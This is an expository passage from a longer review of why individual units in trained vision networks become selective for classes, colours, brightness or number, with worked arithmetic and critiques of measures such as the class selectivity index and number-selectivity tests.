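The causal claim starts from the update rule, under which a ReLU unit's weights change only in response to inputs that switch it on. Suppose that in a training set of 100 images, 50 switch on one unit and five switch on another. In each pass through the data, 50 images change the first unit's weights and five change the second's. If these changes all have the same size and direction, the first unit's weights move ten times as far. But if the 50 changes mostly cancel out, the second unit's weights may move further.

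How often a unit is on also differs from its mean activation. If the first unit outputs 1 for each of its 50 images and the second outputs 10 for each of its five, both have a mean activation of 0.5, but the first still learns from ten times as many images. Mean activation itself matters for the outgoing weight, which follows the rule

change in v = η × (y − ŷ) × a

When the residuals are equal, the outgoing weights of the two units change by the same total amount, because each unit's activations add up to 50. Changes to the incoming weights are proportional to the outgoing weight v, so a larger v makes later changes larger. Activity can therefore reinforce itself while some error remains.

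This advantage need not last. Take two features, each with its own hidden unit and its own output. The input is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the target equals the input, and there are no biases. For a feature with prevalence p, the average changes are

change in w = η × p × (1 − vw) × v

change in v = η × p × (1 − vw) × w

Prevalence multiplies both weight changes, so the weights for a feature present in 10% of the data follow nearly the same path as those for a feature present in 50%, but five times more slowly. If both weights start at 0.1 and η is 0.1, the output for the common feature reaches half its target after about 47 steps, and the output for the rare one after about 231. Both pairs of weights end at 1, so the two units respond equally strongly when their features are present, although their mean activations are 0.5 and 0.1.

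In this case, more frequent activity produces an earlier response but not a stronger one. It causes a lasting difference only if some further condition holds. For example, training might stop before the response to the rare feature catches up, or the two features might share units, so that the one learned first affects how the network learns the other.

### Common and rare features in one network

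Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence in a network whose features do share units. They again used two easy features (the value of one input) and two hard ones (whether an odd number of four inputs equal 1). One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The network trained on 32,768 examples in batches of 512, so a typical batch contained each common feature about 256 times and each rare one about 51 times.

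The networks learned all four features with perfect accuracy, but across 32 random seeds, the rare features explained less of the variance in the last hidden layer than the common features of equal difficulty. Because this result describes the whole layer, it doesn't show whether fewer units responded to the rare features or the same units responded more weakly.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features effectively receive more gradient updates, so networks learn them earlier. For the easy features, this follows almost directly from the update rule, because the rare feature's input is 0 in 90% of the examples and an input of 0 causes no change in the weights attached to it. The explanation fits the hard features less well. A hard feature is absent when zero, two or four of its inputs equal 1, so many examples without the feature still change the relevant weights. The units in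 this experiment are also "leaky" ReLUs, which pass on 1% of a negative sum, so a unit that would otherwise be off still learns at 1% of the normal rate.

Some of the difference, and possibly all of it, could be arithmetic. A feature that is either present or absent has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Let D be the distance between the layer's average activations with and without the feature. If the features are independent, each contributes

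variance from the feature = D² × p(1 − p)

A common feature therefore contributes about 2.8 times as much variance as a rare one even when the network responds equally strongly to both. If all four features had the same D and nothing else affected the layer, each common feature would explain about 37% of the variance and each rare one about 13%.

This applies to the experiment because Lampinen and colleagues drew their test data from the same distribution as their training data, so the rare features were rare in the test as well. They show the result in a bar chart, give no numbers in the text, and do not discuss the effect of p(1 − p). A ratio well above 2.8 between features of equal difficulty would mean that the common feature had the larger D, as the causal claim predicts, while a ratio below 2.8 would mean that the network responded more strongly to the rare feature. Testing the same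 trained networks on data in which every feature is present half the time would remove the arithmetic effect without changing what the networks had learned. Comparisons of common and rare objects in networks trained on scenes also need to take this effect into account.

The causal claim has some support that this arithmetic can't explain. When Lampinen and colleagues changed the order of learning, every feature was present half the time, yet teaching the hard feature first still narrowed the gap. Early learning can therefore leave a lasting difference in a layer. Prevalence could plausibly have the same effect by causing a feature to be learned earlier, but the prevalence experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

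### Why the same difference can give a different selectivity index

Adding a constant to a unit's output for every input doesn't change the variance explained, because that calculation subtracts the mean, but it does change the class selectivity index. A unit with a mean activation of 0.3 for its top class and 0.1 for the others has an index of 0.5. If the unit output 0.9 more for every input, the means would be 1.2 and 1.0, and the index would fall to 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09.

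The index equals the difference between the two means divided by twice their midpoint. For a given difference, doubling the midpoint halves the index.

The two units can even have the same function in a network. If the first unit is on for every input, raising its bias by 0.9 adds 0.9 to each of its activations and turns it into the second. This adds 0.9 times the outgoing weight to the next layer's input, and subtracting the same amount from the bias there cancels it exactly. The network's outputs for these inputs stay the same, but the unit's index falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The index falls because the unit's level of activity has changed, not because its function has.

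The index depends on the ratio between activations, and 0.3 is three times 0.1, whereas 1.2 is only 20% more than 1.0. Ratios make sense for a biological neuron if its responses become noisier as its firing rate rises. An artificial unit has no such built-in noise, and the next layer can easily remove a constant. The size of the difference relative to the spread of activations within each class matters more for telling the classes apart, and the index ignores that spread.

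Average activity may also affect comparisons between networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned shift and scale. With batch normalization, units had much lower selectivity indices but more mutual information with the classes. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and adding a constant to the activation does not change it. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalization discourages units that concentrate on one class and encourages units with information about several. The lower indices could also arise if units were active more often and at a higher level. Comparing the mean activations of the two sets of units would help to separate these explanations.

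### AlexNet units as object detectors

If an index can mislead, a more direct check is to ask how well a unit's activation identifies a class. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, compared several measures on AlexNet, a network from 2012. The 2020 paper by Gale and colleagues added standard measures from signal detection and examined 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers. Both papers used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. The main measures were:

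- the class selectivity index
- precision, the share of a unit's top-ranked images (the top 100 in 2019 and the top 60 in 2020) that belong to one class
- the hit rate with no false alarms, meaning the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class
- maximum informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the threshold and for the class where this difference is largest

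The hit rate is the share of a class's images above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it. The 2019 comparison produced these averages for the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers that follow:

| Hidden layer | Hit rate with no false alarms | Precision | Index, top class | Index, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
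| fc6 | below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A unit whose index of 0.85 suggests strong selectivity for one class scores almost as high for its second-ranked class. With 1,000 classes, a unit can get a high index simply by being inactive most of the time. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 10 for each of 20 classes and 0 for the other 980 would have an index of about 0.96, because the mean over all classes except the top one is only about 0.19. One real unit in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but its top-ranked images came most often from a third class, orangutans (14%).

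The index can also understate selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit with high activations for all classes but slightly higher ones for every image of one class. A suitable threshold separates that class perfectly from the others, yet the index is only 0.06. Another constructed unit is active for only one image. Its index is 1, although it misses every other image in the class.

Precision, by contrast, goes wrong because it describes only the few images that activate a unit most. In the 2019 comparison, monarch butterflies made up 95 of the top 100 images for one unit in fc6, well above the 75% threshold that earlier researchers had used to call a unit an object detector. But the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 monarch images, or 5.8% of the class, which implies that the class had about 1,240 images. A threshold that admits only the top 100 images therefore has a hit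 rate of about 8% and a tiny false-alarm rate, since only five of roughly 720,000 other images pass. A lower threshold would catch more monarchs but also more images of other things.

The effect of lowering the threshold is easy to misread. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* reports false-alarm figures above 99%, but these are the share of images above the threshold that come from other classes, not the false-alarm rate defined in the paper's methods section. The paper also reports a maximum informedness of 0.91, which means that the false-alarm rate is at most 9%. Both figures can be right because other classes supply nearly all the images. An average class has about 722 of the 721,536 images. A unit that catches all 722 along with 9% of the others also catches about 64,900 wrong images, so almost 99% of the images above the threshold are wrong. Such a unit is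 a poor detector on its own, but it separates its class from the rest far better than a reader would expect from "99% false alarms".

Gale and colleagues then looked at units in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, trained on either ImageNet or photographs of scenes. They chose units that a method called network dissection had identified as object detectors, including bus detectors. The method compares the image area where a unit is active with the area an object covers, and divides their overlap by their combined area. A unit counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04. If the active area and the bus each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. As in AlexNet, the units had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates for object classification. But network dissection measures where in an image a unit is active, and a unit could respond to a bus in a photograph whose official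 label is something else, so some of the errors may come from the labels.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence supports this for the classes and networks they tested, but those networks are now old. Dravid and colleagues found in 2026 that some recurring units become more selective as models grow, so newer networks could contain better detectors, though only among a shrinking fraction of their units.

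### Selectivity without perfect detection

A unit with a weak preference for a class is a bad detector on its own, but it can still help the network identify the class because later layers combine many units. Suppose each of 100 units is on for 60% of the images of a class and 40% of other images, so each has an informedness of only 0.2. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires more than 50 of them to be on has a hit rate of about 97% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Real units often make the same errors, so combining them helps less.

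In AlexNet's output layer, for example, the goldfinch unit had a hit rate of only 8.4% with no false alarms, measured before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. By that standard, even a unit trained to indicate goldfinches is a poor detector. Yet the network had classified all the goldfinch images in the test correctly, because it picks the class with the highest output for each image rather than applying one threshold to all images. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the strict measure misses something, since almost all goldfinch images activated the unit more than most other images did.

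*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) makes the reply with evidence from hidden units. Morcos and colleagues had found that a unit's selectivity index poorly predicts how much the network's overall performance drops when the unit is switched off. The 2018 paper instead measured the drop in accuracy on individual classes, and found that selectivity predicted it reasonably well. Overall accuracy can hide this damage because each class may contribute so little to it. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit can eliminate all accuracy on one class while lowering overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

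Other work suggests a weaker link between a unit's selectivity and its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, gives a correlation of only about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class. (The sign is presumably negative because a loss of accuracy is counted as a negative change.) Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, also found a weak association, and the class that depended most on a unit was rarely the one for which the unit was most selective. The selectivity index may account for part of this weakness, since Gale and colleagues suggest that its flaws help explain why Morcos and colleagues saw so little connection between selectivity and importance.

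Selectivity may matter more during training than afterward. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing class selectivity during the first passes through the training data impairs learning. Switching off units in a trained network could not have revealed this, because by then the network may no longer depend on the selective units that helped it learn.

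## The view that units track brightness, colour and other simple image statistics

In the image-statistics view, many units that appear to respond to objects, categories or numbers are responding to something simpler that varies with them, such as brightness, contrast, area or hue. For example, a unit that is active only for photographs of polar bears may respond to the shape of the bear or to the large white area of fur and snow. Even a perfect measure of selectivity does not identify which feature the unit responds to.

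If the unit tracks brightness, it should respond equally to bears and to other things in equally bright images, and its response should fall when an experimenter darkens a photograph of a bear. But it is difficult to change one statistic at a time. For example, adding a dot to an image of dots also increases their total area, unless the experimenter changes another statistic, dot size, by shrinking the other dots.

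Some of these statistics, such as area, also count as signal strength, but a suitable pair of colours can separate brightness from it.

### A red square and a green square

For colour values R, G and B in linear light, which means that the values are proportional to the physical amount of light,

luminance = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Take a pure red square with the value 200 and a pure green square of the same size with the value 100:

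| Square | Channel signal | Luminance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 42.5 |
| Green | 100 | 71.5 |

The two explanations predict opposite preferences. A unit with equal weights on the three channels responds twice as strongly to the red square as to the green one, while a unit whose weights match the luminance formula responds about 1.7 times as strongly to the green square.

The example works only if 200 and 100 are linear values, meaning that they are proportional to light intensity. Image files usually store values on a curve that reserves more of the range for dark tones, and networks usually receive these stored values. If 200 and 100 are stored values under sRGB, the common standard for screens, the red square also has the higher luminance (about 0.12 against 0.09, where white is 1), and the two explanations lead to the same prediction. Raising the stored green value to 120 makes the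 green square brighter again. An experimenter who doesn't convert stored values to linear ones could therefore choose a pair of colours that fails to distinguish the two explanations.

There is little reason to expect a unit to follow the luminance formula exactly. The formula gives green the most weight because it is based on human vision, and nothing in the update rule favours green. A network would have to learn the human weighting from its data, for instance from labels that depend on what people see as bright. In most photographs, however, the red, green and blue channels rise and fall together, so a unit that adds them equally will correlate closely with luminance. Distinguishing the two requires saturated colours, so the colour channels of maze-playing agents are useful here. Studies of photographs usually measure average pixel value instead of luminance.

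### Brightness and contrast in VGG-16

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much single units reveal about such statistics in VGG-16, an image network from 2014. They randomly sampled 250 units from each layer, presented 1,500 ImageNet photographs and recorded the units' activations, taken before the ReLU in convolutional layers. For each unit, they computed statistics of its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, which ranges from 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer to the whole image in late layers. They defined luminosity as the average pixel value and contrast as the average output of a standard filter for local changes in brightness.

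Their measure was

information share = I(activation; statistic) / H(statistic)

I is the mutual information between the activation and the statistic, and H is the entropy of the statistic, which measures its total uncertainty. The share is 0 if the activation gives no information about luminosity and 1 if it determines luminosity. The measure also picks up curved relationships that a correlation would miss.

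Luminosity information fell from layer to layer in both the trained network and an untrained one, but training caused a very large loss in the first layer. Muratore and colleagues attribute this loss to training producing filters whose positive and negative weights nearly balance. A filter with weights of 1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels gives 40 for the values 100 and 60, and still gives 40 if both values rise by 50. In an untrained network, the few weights of a small filter often have the same sign, so its output rises with the total light. The average weights of the first-layer filters in the two networks fit this explanation.

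A balanced filter still responds to some changes in lighting. If the light doubles, the two pixels become 200 and 120 and the output doubles to 80. The filter responds to the difference between the pixels, which is what contrast measures, rather than to their overall level. Accordingly, trained units in early layers carried more information about contrast than untrained ones. This information peaked in the third convolutional layer and then fell sharply, ending below the untrained level. Information about corners and the dominant orientation of edges peaked in the fifth. Information about the image's category stayed low for about half the depth of the network, rose in the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones.

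To test whether depth alone caused the late losses, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to some layer and random weights after it. Luminosity information stayed higher in the hybrids than in the fully trained network. Contrast information kept growing through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. Training therefore removes luminosity and contrast information from single units, at least in VGG-16.

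The result is mixed evidence for the image-statistics view. It supports the view for early units and for contrast, but a typical trained unit tracks brightness less than a random one does. The measure is also correlational, so a unit that responds to the texture of snow will carry information about brightness because snow is bright.

Image statistics have a clearer effect on how active units are. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared average activations in four trained networks and found that first-layer filters for coarse patterns responded much more strongly than filters for fine ones. The paper attributes this to natural images, in which coarse variation has more energy on average. But image statistics did not fully determine activity, because the most active filters in the first network were black and blue, while the other three networks showed no such pattern.

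### Measuring whether a unit responds to colour

Colour offers a better test than brightness because researchers have changed the colours in training as well as measuring responses. Most of this work uses a colour selectivity index. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, give it as

α = 1 − (sum of activations for greyscale patches) / (sum of activations for colour patches)

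The patches are the pieces of images that activate the unit most, and the greyscale patches are the same pieces without colour. Following earlier work, Zini and colleagues count a unit as highly colour-selective if α is above 0.25 and as basically colour-blind if it is below 0.1.

If the greyscale conversion preserves luminance, the index separates colour from brightness. A unit that computes luminance responds equally to the colour and grey versions of a patch and scores 0. A unit with a weight only on the red channel responds to the red square above with 200 and to its grey copy with 42.5, and scores 0.79. Because the patches are chosen for producing the unit's strongest responses, almost any alteration will tend to lower the response, so a small positive score doesn't establish that colour matters.

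*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* uses a different index under the same name. It averages the patches that activate a unit most and measures how far the main direction of colour variation in the average lies from the grey axis. By this index, about 40% of units in the first layer of VGG-M, another early image network, were colour-selective, as were 30% in the second layer and about 20% in deeper layers. But a unit that detects ladybirds by their spots would have a red average image whether or not its response depended on the red. The greyscale version of the index is safer because it measures how the unit responds when the colour is removed.

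### Do units prefer the hues of their training images?

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) applied the greyscale index to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The distribution of hues that the colour-selective units preferred had a correlation of 0.965 with the distribution of hues in ImageNet. More units tended to prefer the hues that are more common in ImageNet.

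This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Arias and colleagues identified the units' preferences using patches from the same ImageNet pictures that supplied the colour distribution. If a unit responds equally to every colour from red to yellow, but ImageNet contains more orange than red or yellow, the unit's top patches will be mostly orange and it will appear to prefer orange. Some correlation would arise this way even in a network that had never seen ImageNet. Testing an untrained encoder would show how much, as would using a second photograph collection with different colours. The coefficient also compares two overall distributions, so it can't show that any particular unit acquired its hue preference from the data.

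Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, avoided this problem by presenting uniform colours instead of photographs. They trained 30 designs of small convolutional network, ten times each, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. For each unit, they found the hues that raised and lowered its response most.

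Before training, most units tuned to a hue responded most to red, yellow, green, cyan, blue or magenta, the hues in which every colour channel is fully on or fully off. This follows from the input format, because an untrained unit that responds to a channel generally responds most when that channel is at its maximum. Training increased the share of units tuned to green and magenta and reduced the share tuned to the other four. It also produced some units that responded most to orange-red or to a blue close to cyan.

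Harris and colleagues gave all the test colours the same "lightness", but the colours still differed in luminance. Pure green has about ten times the luminance of pure blue, and yellow has the highest luminance of the six colours. The share of units tuned to yellow fell with training, whereas it should have risen if training had simply taught units to follow luminance. Total channel signal doesn't explain the pattern either. The shares tuned to green (one channel) and magenta (two) both rose, while those tuned to red (one) and yellow (two) both fell.

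The researchers then rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees and trained new networks. The group of units that had preferred orange-red now preferred green, exactly 90 degrees away. The main peaks moved too, but only to the nearest fully-on or fully-off colours. In another control, they kept the original colours but changed the input format to CIELAB, which codes each pixel as lightness, green against red, and blue against yellow. Units tuned to orange-red and cyan-blue still appeared.

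Unlike the CLIP correlation, this shows a change in the data followed by a change in the units. But the rotation changed both how often each hue occurred and which hues went with which class, so it does not establish which property of the data matters. A further control suggests that frequency alone is not enough. Colour-opponent units respond more strongly to some hues than to black, and less strongly to others. Most of these units disappeared when Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the three channels of each image, while units with the equivalent response to light and dark stripes remained. The shuffled images still contained plenty of colour, but a given colour was no longer consistently associated with any class.

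Zini and colleagues changed the training task more directly. They used self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. The standard alterations include large random changes in hue and saturation, and sometimes conversion to grey. A unit that responds to hue then gives different outputs for the two copies, which increases the error. Zini and colleagues instead used Planckian jitter, which changes colours only as natural changes in lighting would, from the reddish light of a body at 3,000 kelvin to the bluish light of one at 15,000 kelvin.

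Encoders trained with the standard alterations had far fewer colour-selective units in their last layer than encoders trained with Planckian jitter. Removing only the conversion to grey from the standard alterations also increased the number considerably. Zini and colleagues report the counts in a chart. They used a single fixed random seed, so the size of the effect in other runs is unknown. Results from linear classifiers that read the whole layer are consistent with the counts. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, the classifier identified 42.75% of flowers correctly after Planckian jitter and 30% after the standard alterations. For general objects, the standard alterations gave the better result, 59.93% against 47.31%.

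The two kinds of training started from the same photographs, with the same distribution of hues, yet produced different numbers of colour-selective units. A dataset's colours therefore do not determine how much a network's units respond to colour. However, the alterations changed the colours that reached the network, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the task.

### Units that seem to respond to number

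*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reports that a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs contained units that respond to a particular number of things, such as five, whatever the things look like. Such units would be much harder to explain by a simple image statistic than a unit that responds to redness.

They presented images of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the last convolutional layer. Because area and density usually rise with number, they used three sets of images:

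- dots of random size and spacing
- dots whose total area and density stayed the same for every number
- items of different shapes, spread so that the smallest outline enclosing them all had the same area

Each set had seven images of each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed between numbers at a significance level of 0.01, with no significant effect of the set or of the interaction between set and number. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Each position in a filter's output map counted as a separate unit, so many of the 3,601 share the same weights. On average, each number-selective unit responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

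The controls rule out the simplest explanations for a unit that truly passes all the tests. If a unit only measured the total area of the dots, its response would vary with number in the first set but not in the second. The weak point is the "no significant effect" criterion, because a test with few images can easily miss a real difference.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 images for each combination of number and set, about 2% of units passed, and with 80, none did. They also applied the original test to an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network. They conclude that the number-selective units resulted from the small sample.

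Chance alone can't explain the original count of 3,601 units. If no unit responded to anything, about 1% of them, or fewer than 400, would pass the test for number by accident. Zhang and Wu stress that the network had far more units than the experimenters had images, but that ratio does not affect the test for any single unit.

A better explanation is that the original test was too weak to detect effects of the image set. Suppose a unit responds to number but also responds more to one set than to another, by 0.3 standard deviations. With seven images per number, each set has 112 images, and a simple comparison of the two sets gives a p-value of about 0.025. This is above the 0.01 threshold, so the unit is classed as indifferent to the set. With 80 images per number, the same difference is more than seven times its standard error, so the unit is excluded from the count even though it still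 responds to number.

On this reading, the reanalysis undermines the claim that the units' responses are independent of size, spacing and shape, but leaves open whether the units respond to number at all. When Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to count dots, 68.4% of its units passed the strict test, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per combination. Even this network's answers depended on size. Its accuracy was 95.6% on new images of the same kind, but 64.2% when object sizes varied by 50% more than in training.

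### Number and faces without training

Zhang and Wu treat the result for the untrained network as a sign that something is wrong with the method, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) present a similar result as a discovery in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They randomly permuted the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer of AlexNet, which keeps the values of the weights but destroys the patterns from training. Some units were still tuned to number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up to the 2019 study, cites such findings as a sign that number sense arises from mechanisms built into such networks. Similarly, *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites work in which units of an untrained network responded selectively to faces.

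Both sides have to accept that units can pass the original test without training on objects, which rules out the explanation that learning to recognise objects created the tuning. The untrained units could still be responding either to number or to some statistic that random filters happen to measure. Random filters respond to edges and patches of light, so the second possibility needs serious consideration before anyone speaks of an inborn number sense.

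Training may matter more for coding number in photographs than in images of dots. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared a trained and an untrained AlexNet and concluded that the coding of number in such scenes depends on visual experience. The study measured the joint activity of groups of units, which can carry number information that no single unit in the group carries.

### Contrast as a substitute for number

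A good candidate for the hidden statistic must rise with number even when area and density don't. Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, propose one. A Fourier transform splits an image into striped patterns of every orientation and fineness and gives the strength of each. They added up these strengths over the main range of finenesses for images with different numbers of items. If the contrast between the items and the background is fixed, the sum closely follows

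summed Fourier power ≈ k × n^0.47

where n is the number of items and k is a constant. Doubling the number therefore raises the sum by nearly 40%. The size of the items has little effect, and their spacing and shape have only small ones. Holding total area constant, as in the second image set of Nasr and colleagues, would barely change the relationship. Their dot images also had only two pixel values, which makes them a case of fixed contrast.

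Paul and colleagues mostly used human brain imaging and ran no network, but they compared their formula with response curves from two earlier network studies. The curves, which came from units whose response rises steadily with number, followed summed Fourier power more closely than number. In the human data, early visual areas also followed Fourier power more closely, but the later areas, which respond most to a particular number, followed number more closely.

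Steadily rising responses can still produce units with a preferred number. Approximate the summed power as P = √n, and let one unit output P and another output max(0, P − 2). A third unit that subtracts twice the second from the first responds most to four dots, although it receives nothing but Fourier power:

| Number of dots | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Response of the third unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
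| Response with 50% more contrast | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row can be used to test real units. Paul and colleagues found that summed power rises in proportion to contrast, so if a unit tracks Fourier power, darker dots on the same background should lower its preferred number, here from four to about two. If the unit tracks number instead, its preference should not change. The test could mislead if an earlier layer divides its activations by the image's contrast, because that would cancel the shift.

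Researchers can also use carefully designed images to measure how much such statistics influence a network's decisions. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave networks and people the same comparison task, varying number and non-numerical features across the images so that they could estimate the contribution of each. This design measures choices, but researchers could also measure how single units respond to the same images.

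### Whether deep units still carry these statistics

The results for VGG-16 are also the best argument against the image-statistics view. Researchers find most object-selective units in deep layers. In VGG-M, for example, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* found no class selectivity in the shallow layers, and more than half the units in the fifth convolutional layer scored above 0.6 on its class index. If training removes luminosity and contrast information from deep units, these statistics can hardly explain why those units respond to objects.

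This argument is convincing for average brightness and the typical deep unit. It is less convincing for a minority of units, because Muratore and colleagues report averages over each layer. If 25 of 250 units had an information share of 0.5 for luminosity and the rest had none, the average would be only 0.05. The unusual units that researchers tend to single out as detectors could therefore still track brightness. Colour also seems to persist into deeper layers than brightness does, because 20% of the deeper units in VGG-M were colour-selective. In CLIP, the deeper layers contain more units that respond to a written colour name whatever the colour of the letters, and no simple image statistic explains those units.

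The argument is weaker still for number. Muratore and colleagues used photographs, and a unit that ignores contrast in a crowded photograph may respond to it in an image of only a few dots. Their contrast measure also differs from summed Fourier power, so losing information about one does not guarantee losing information about the other. The argument does not apply to untrained networks, because deep units lose contrast information through training.

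## The view that training gradients decide what each unit responds to

Training changes a unit's responses only by changing weights, either the unit's own or those of earlier layers. Apart from weight decay, the gradient determines all these changes. In the gradient view, a unit therefore comes to respond to the features that reduced the network's error when its weights moved towards them. The view also holds that units come to differ because they start with slightly different random weights, and training amplifies the differences until some units respond strongly to a feature and others barely respond to it.

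### How one unit's progress slows the others

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a hypothesis for a network with one hidden layer. The network makes one prediction for each training input, so all the hidden units share the same error, or residual, but they differ in which inputs switch them on. If a unit happens to be on mostly when a useful feature is present, its updates point mostly in the same direction and its response to the feature grows. Its outgoing weight grows too, which makes its later updates larger. The updates largely cancel for a unit that is on for an unrelated mixture of inputs.

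As the well-aligned unit grows, the network's predictions improve, which shrinks the residual for every unit. Units that had only begun to align with the feature then get smaller gradient updates, which weight decay can outweigh. For example, a weight of 0.1 grows if it gains 0.02 per step from the gradient and loses 5% of its value, or 0.005, to weight decay. Once the residual has fallen to a tenth of its earlier size, the gradient adds only 0.002 per step and the same weight shrinks. Even without weight decay, units with small starting weights stay weak because most of the error that would have made them grow is gone.

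### An illustration with two units

A simple calculation shows how much a small head start can matter. It is an illustration, not a model of a real network. Let m be a unit's alignment with a useful feature, and suppose that m grows at the rate m² while the residual is still close to its starting value. Then

m at time t = m₀ / (1 − m₀t)

where m₀ is the starting alignment. Two units that start at 0.02 and 0.01 develop as follows:

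| Time | Unit starting at 0.02 | Unit starting at 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 6 |
| 45 | 0.200 | 0.018 | 11 |

If growth is proportional to m instead of m², both alignments increase by the same percentage in any period, and their ratio stays at 2. An initial lead therefore grows in relative terms only when growth rises more than proportionally with alignment.

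A small initial difference between two units becomes a large, lasting one only if their alignments grow faster than proportionally and the units share a residual. Suppose the network's output is the sum of the two alignments, the target is 1, and each alignment m grows at the rate residual × m². If the units start at 0.02 and 0.01, they end at about 0.98 and 0.02. With growth proportional to m, they end at 0.67 and 0.33. If growth follows m² but each unit has its own residual and its own target of 1, both end at 1, and the initial difference affects only how soon each gets there.

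### When a head start outweighs a better feature

Multiplying three weights together can produce growth at the rate m². *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy network that passes each input through its own chain of weights and adds up the results. With three weights a, b and c in a chain, the gradient for a is proportional to b × c. If the three are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its own square. With two weights in a chain, the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so if they are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its own size.

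Zhao and colleagues describe the time a chain needs to become significant as a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends on the starting weights. The speed is the sum, over the training inputs, of the feature's value times the target. For three equal weights this gives

time = 1 / (speed × starting weight)

Signal strength, prevalence and predictivity all affect what a unit responds to by changing how fast it learns each feature. Doubling a feature's amplitude doubles the learning speed, as does making the feature present in twice as many inputs with the same relation to the target. In this toy network, the causes that other explanations emphasise therefore act through the gradient, and the result also depends on the random starting weights.

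A feature that correlates less with the target can still be learned first if it happens to start with a larger weight. Suppose feature A has a speed of 1 and a starting weight of 0.01, while feature B, which correlates less with the target, has a speed of 0.6 and a starting weight of 0.02. In the deeper chains, A takes 100 units of time and B takes 83, so the network learns B first. With only two equal weights per chain, the time to grow to 1 is ln(1/starting weight)/speed, which is 4.6 for A and 6.5 for B, so the network learns A first. As the starting weights become extremely small, their relative sizes stop affecting the order in the two-weight case but still affect it in the deeper case. A large limitation of the toy network as a model of hidden units is that each chain belongs to a single input, so training can change how strongly the chain responds but not what it responds to.

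### Nine units out of 512

In networks with ordinary hidden units, training can also turn a unit's weights towards a different feature. Göring and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU units on lists of 35 inputs to predict the product of four of them. This is a form of parity, which Lampinen and colleagues used as their hard feature. The four relevant inputs are no stronger than the other 31, and none of them predicts the target on its own, so signal strength can't explain a preference for them.

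With 100 training examples, the units stayed close to their starting state. With 1,000, nine of the 512 units correlated strongly with the target, and only those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the rest. These measurements of single units match the hypothesis's prediction that a few units will be strong while the large majority remain weak.

The theory in the paper supports only part of the hypothesis. Göring and colleagues first derive a simple version where each unit responds to the average effect of all the others. It roughly predicts the point at which learning begins, but it greatly underestimates how much the network improves beyond that point, because all its units follow the same distribution and none can gain an advantage over the others. They then let the penalty on large weights differ from input to input. When the weights on an input grow, the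 penalty for that input falls, which lets them grow further. The revised theory closely matches the test error of trained networks across different amounts of data and noise.

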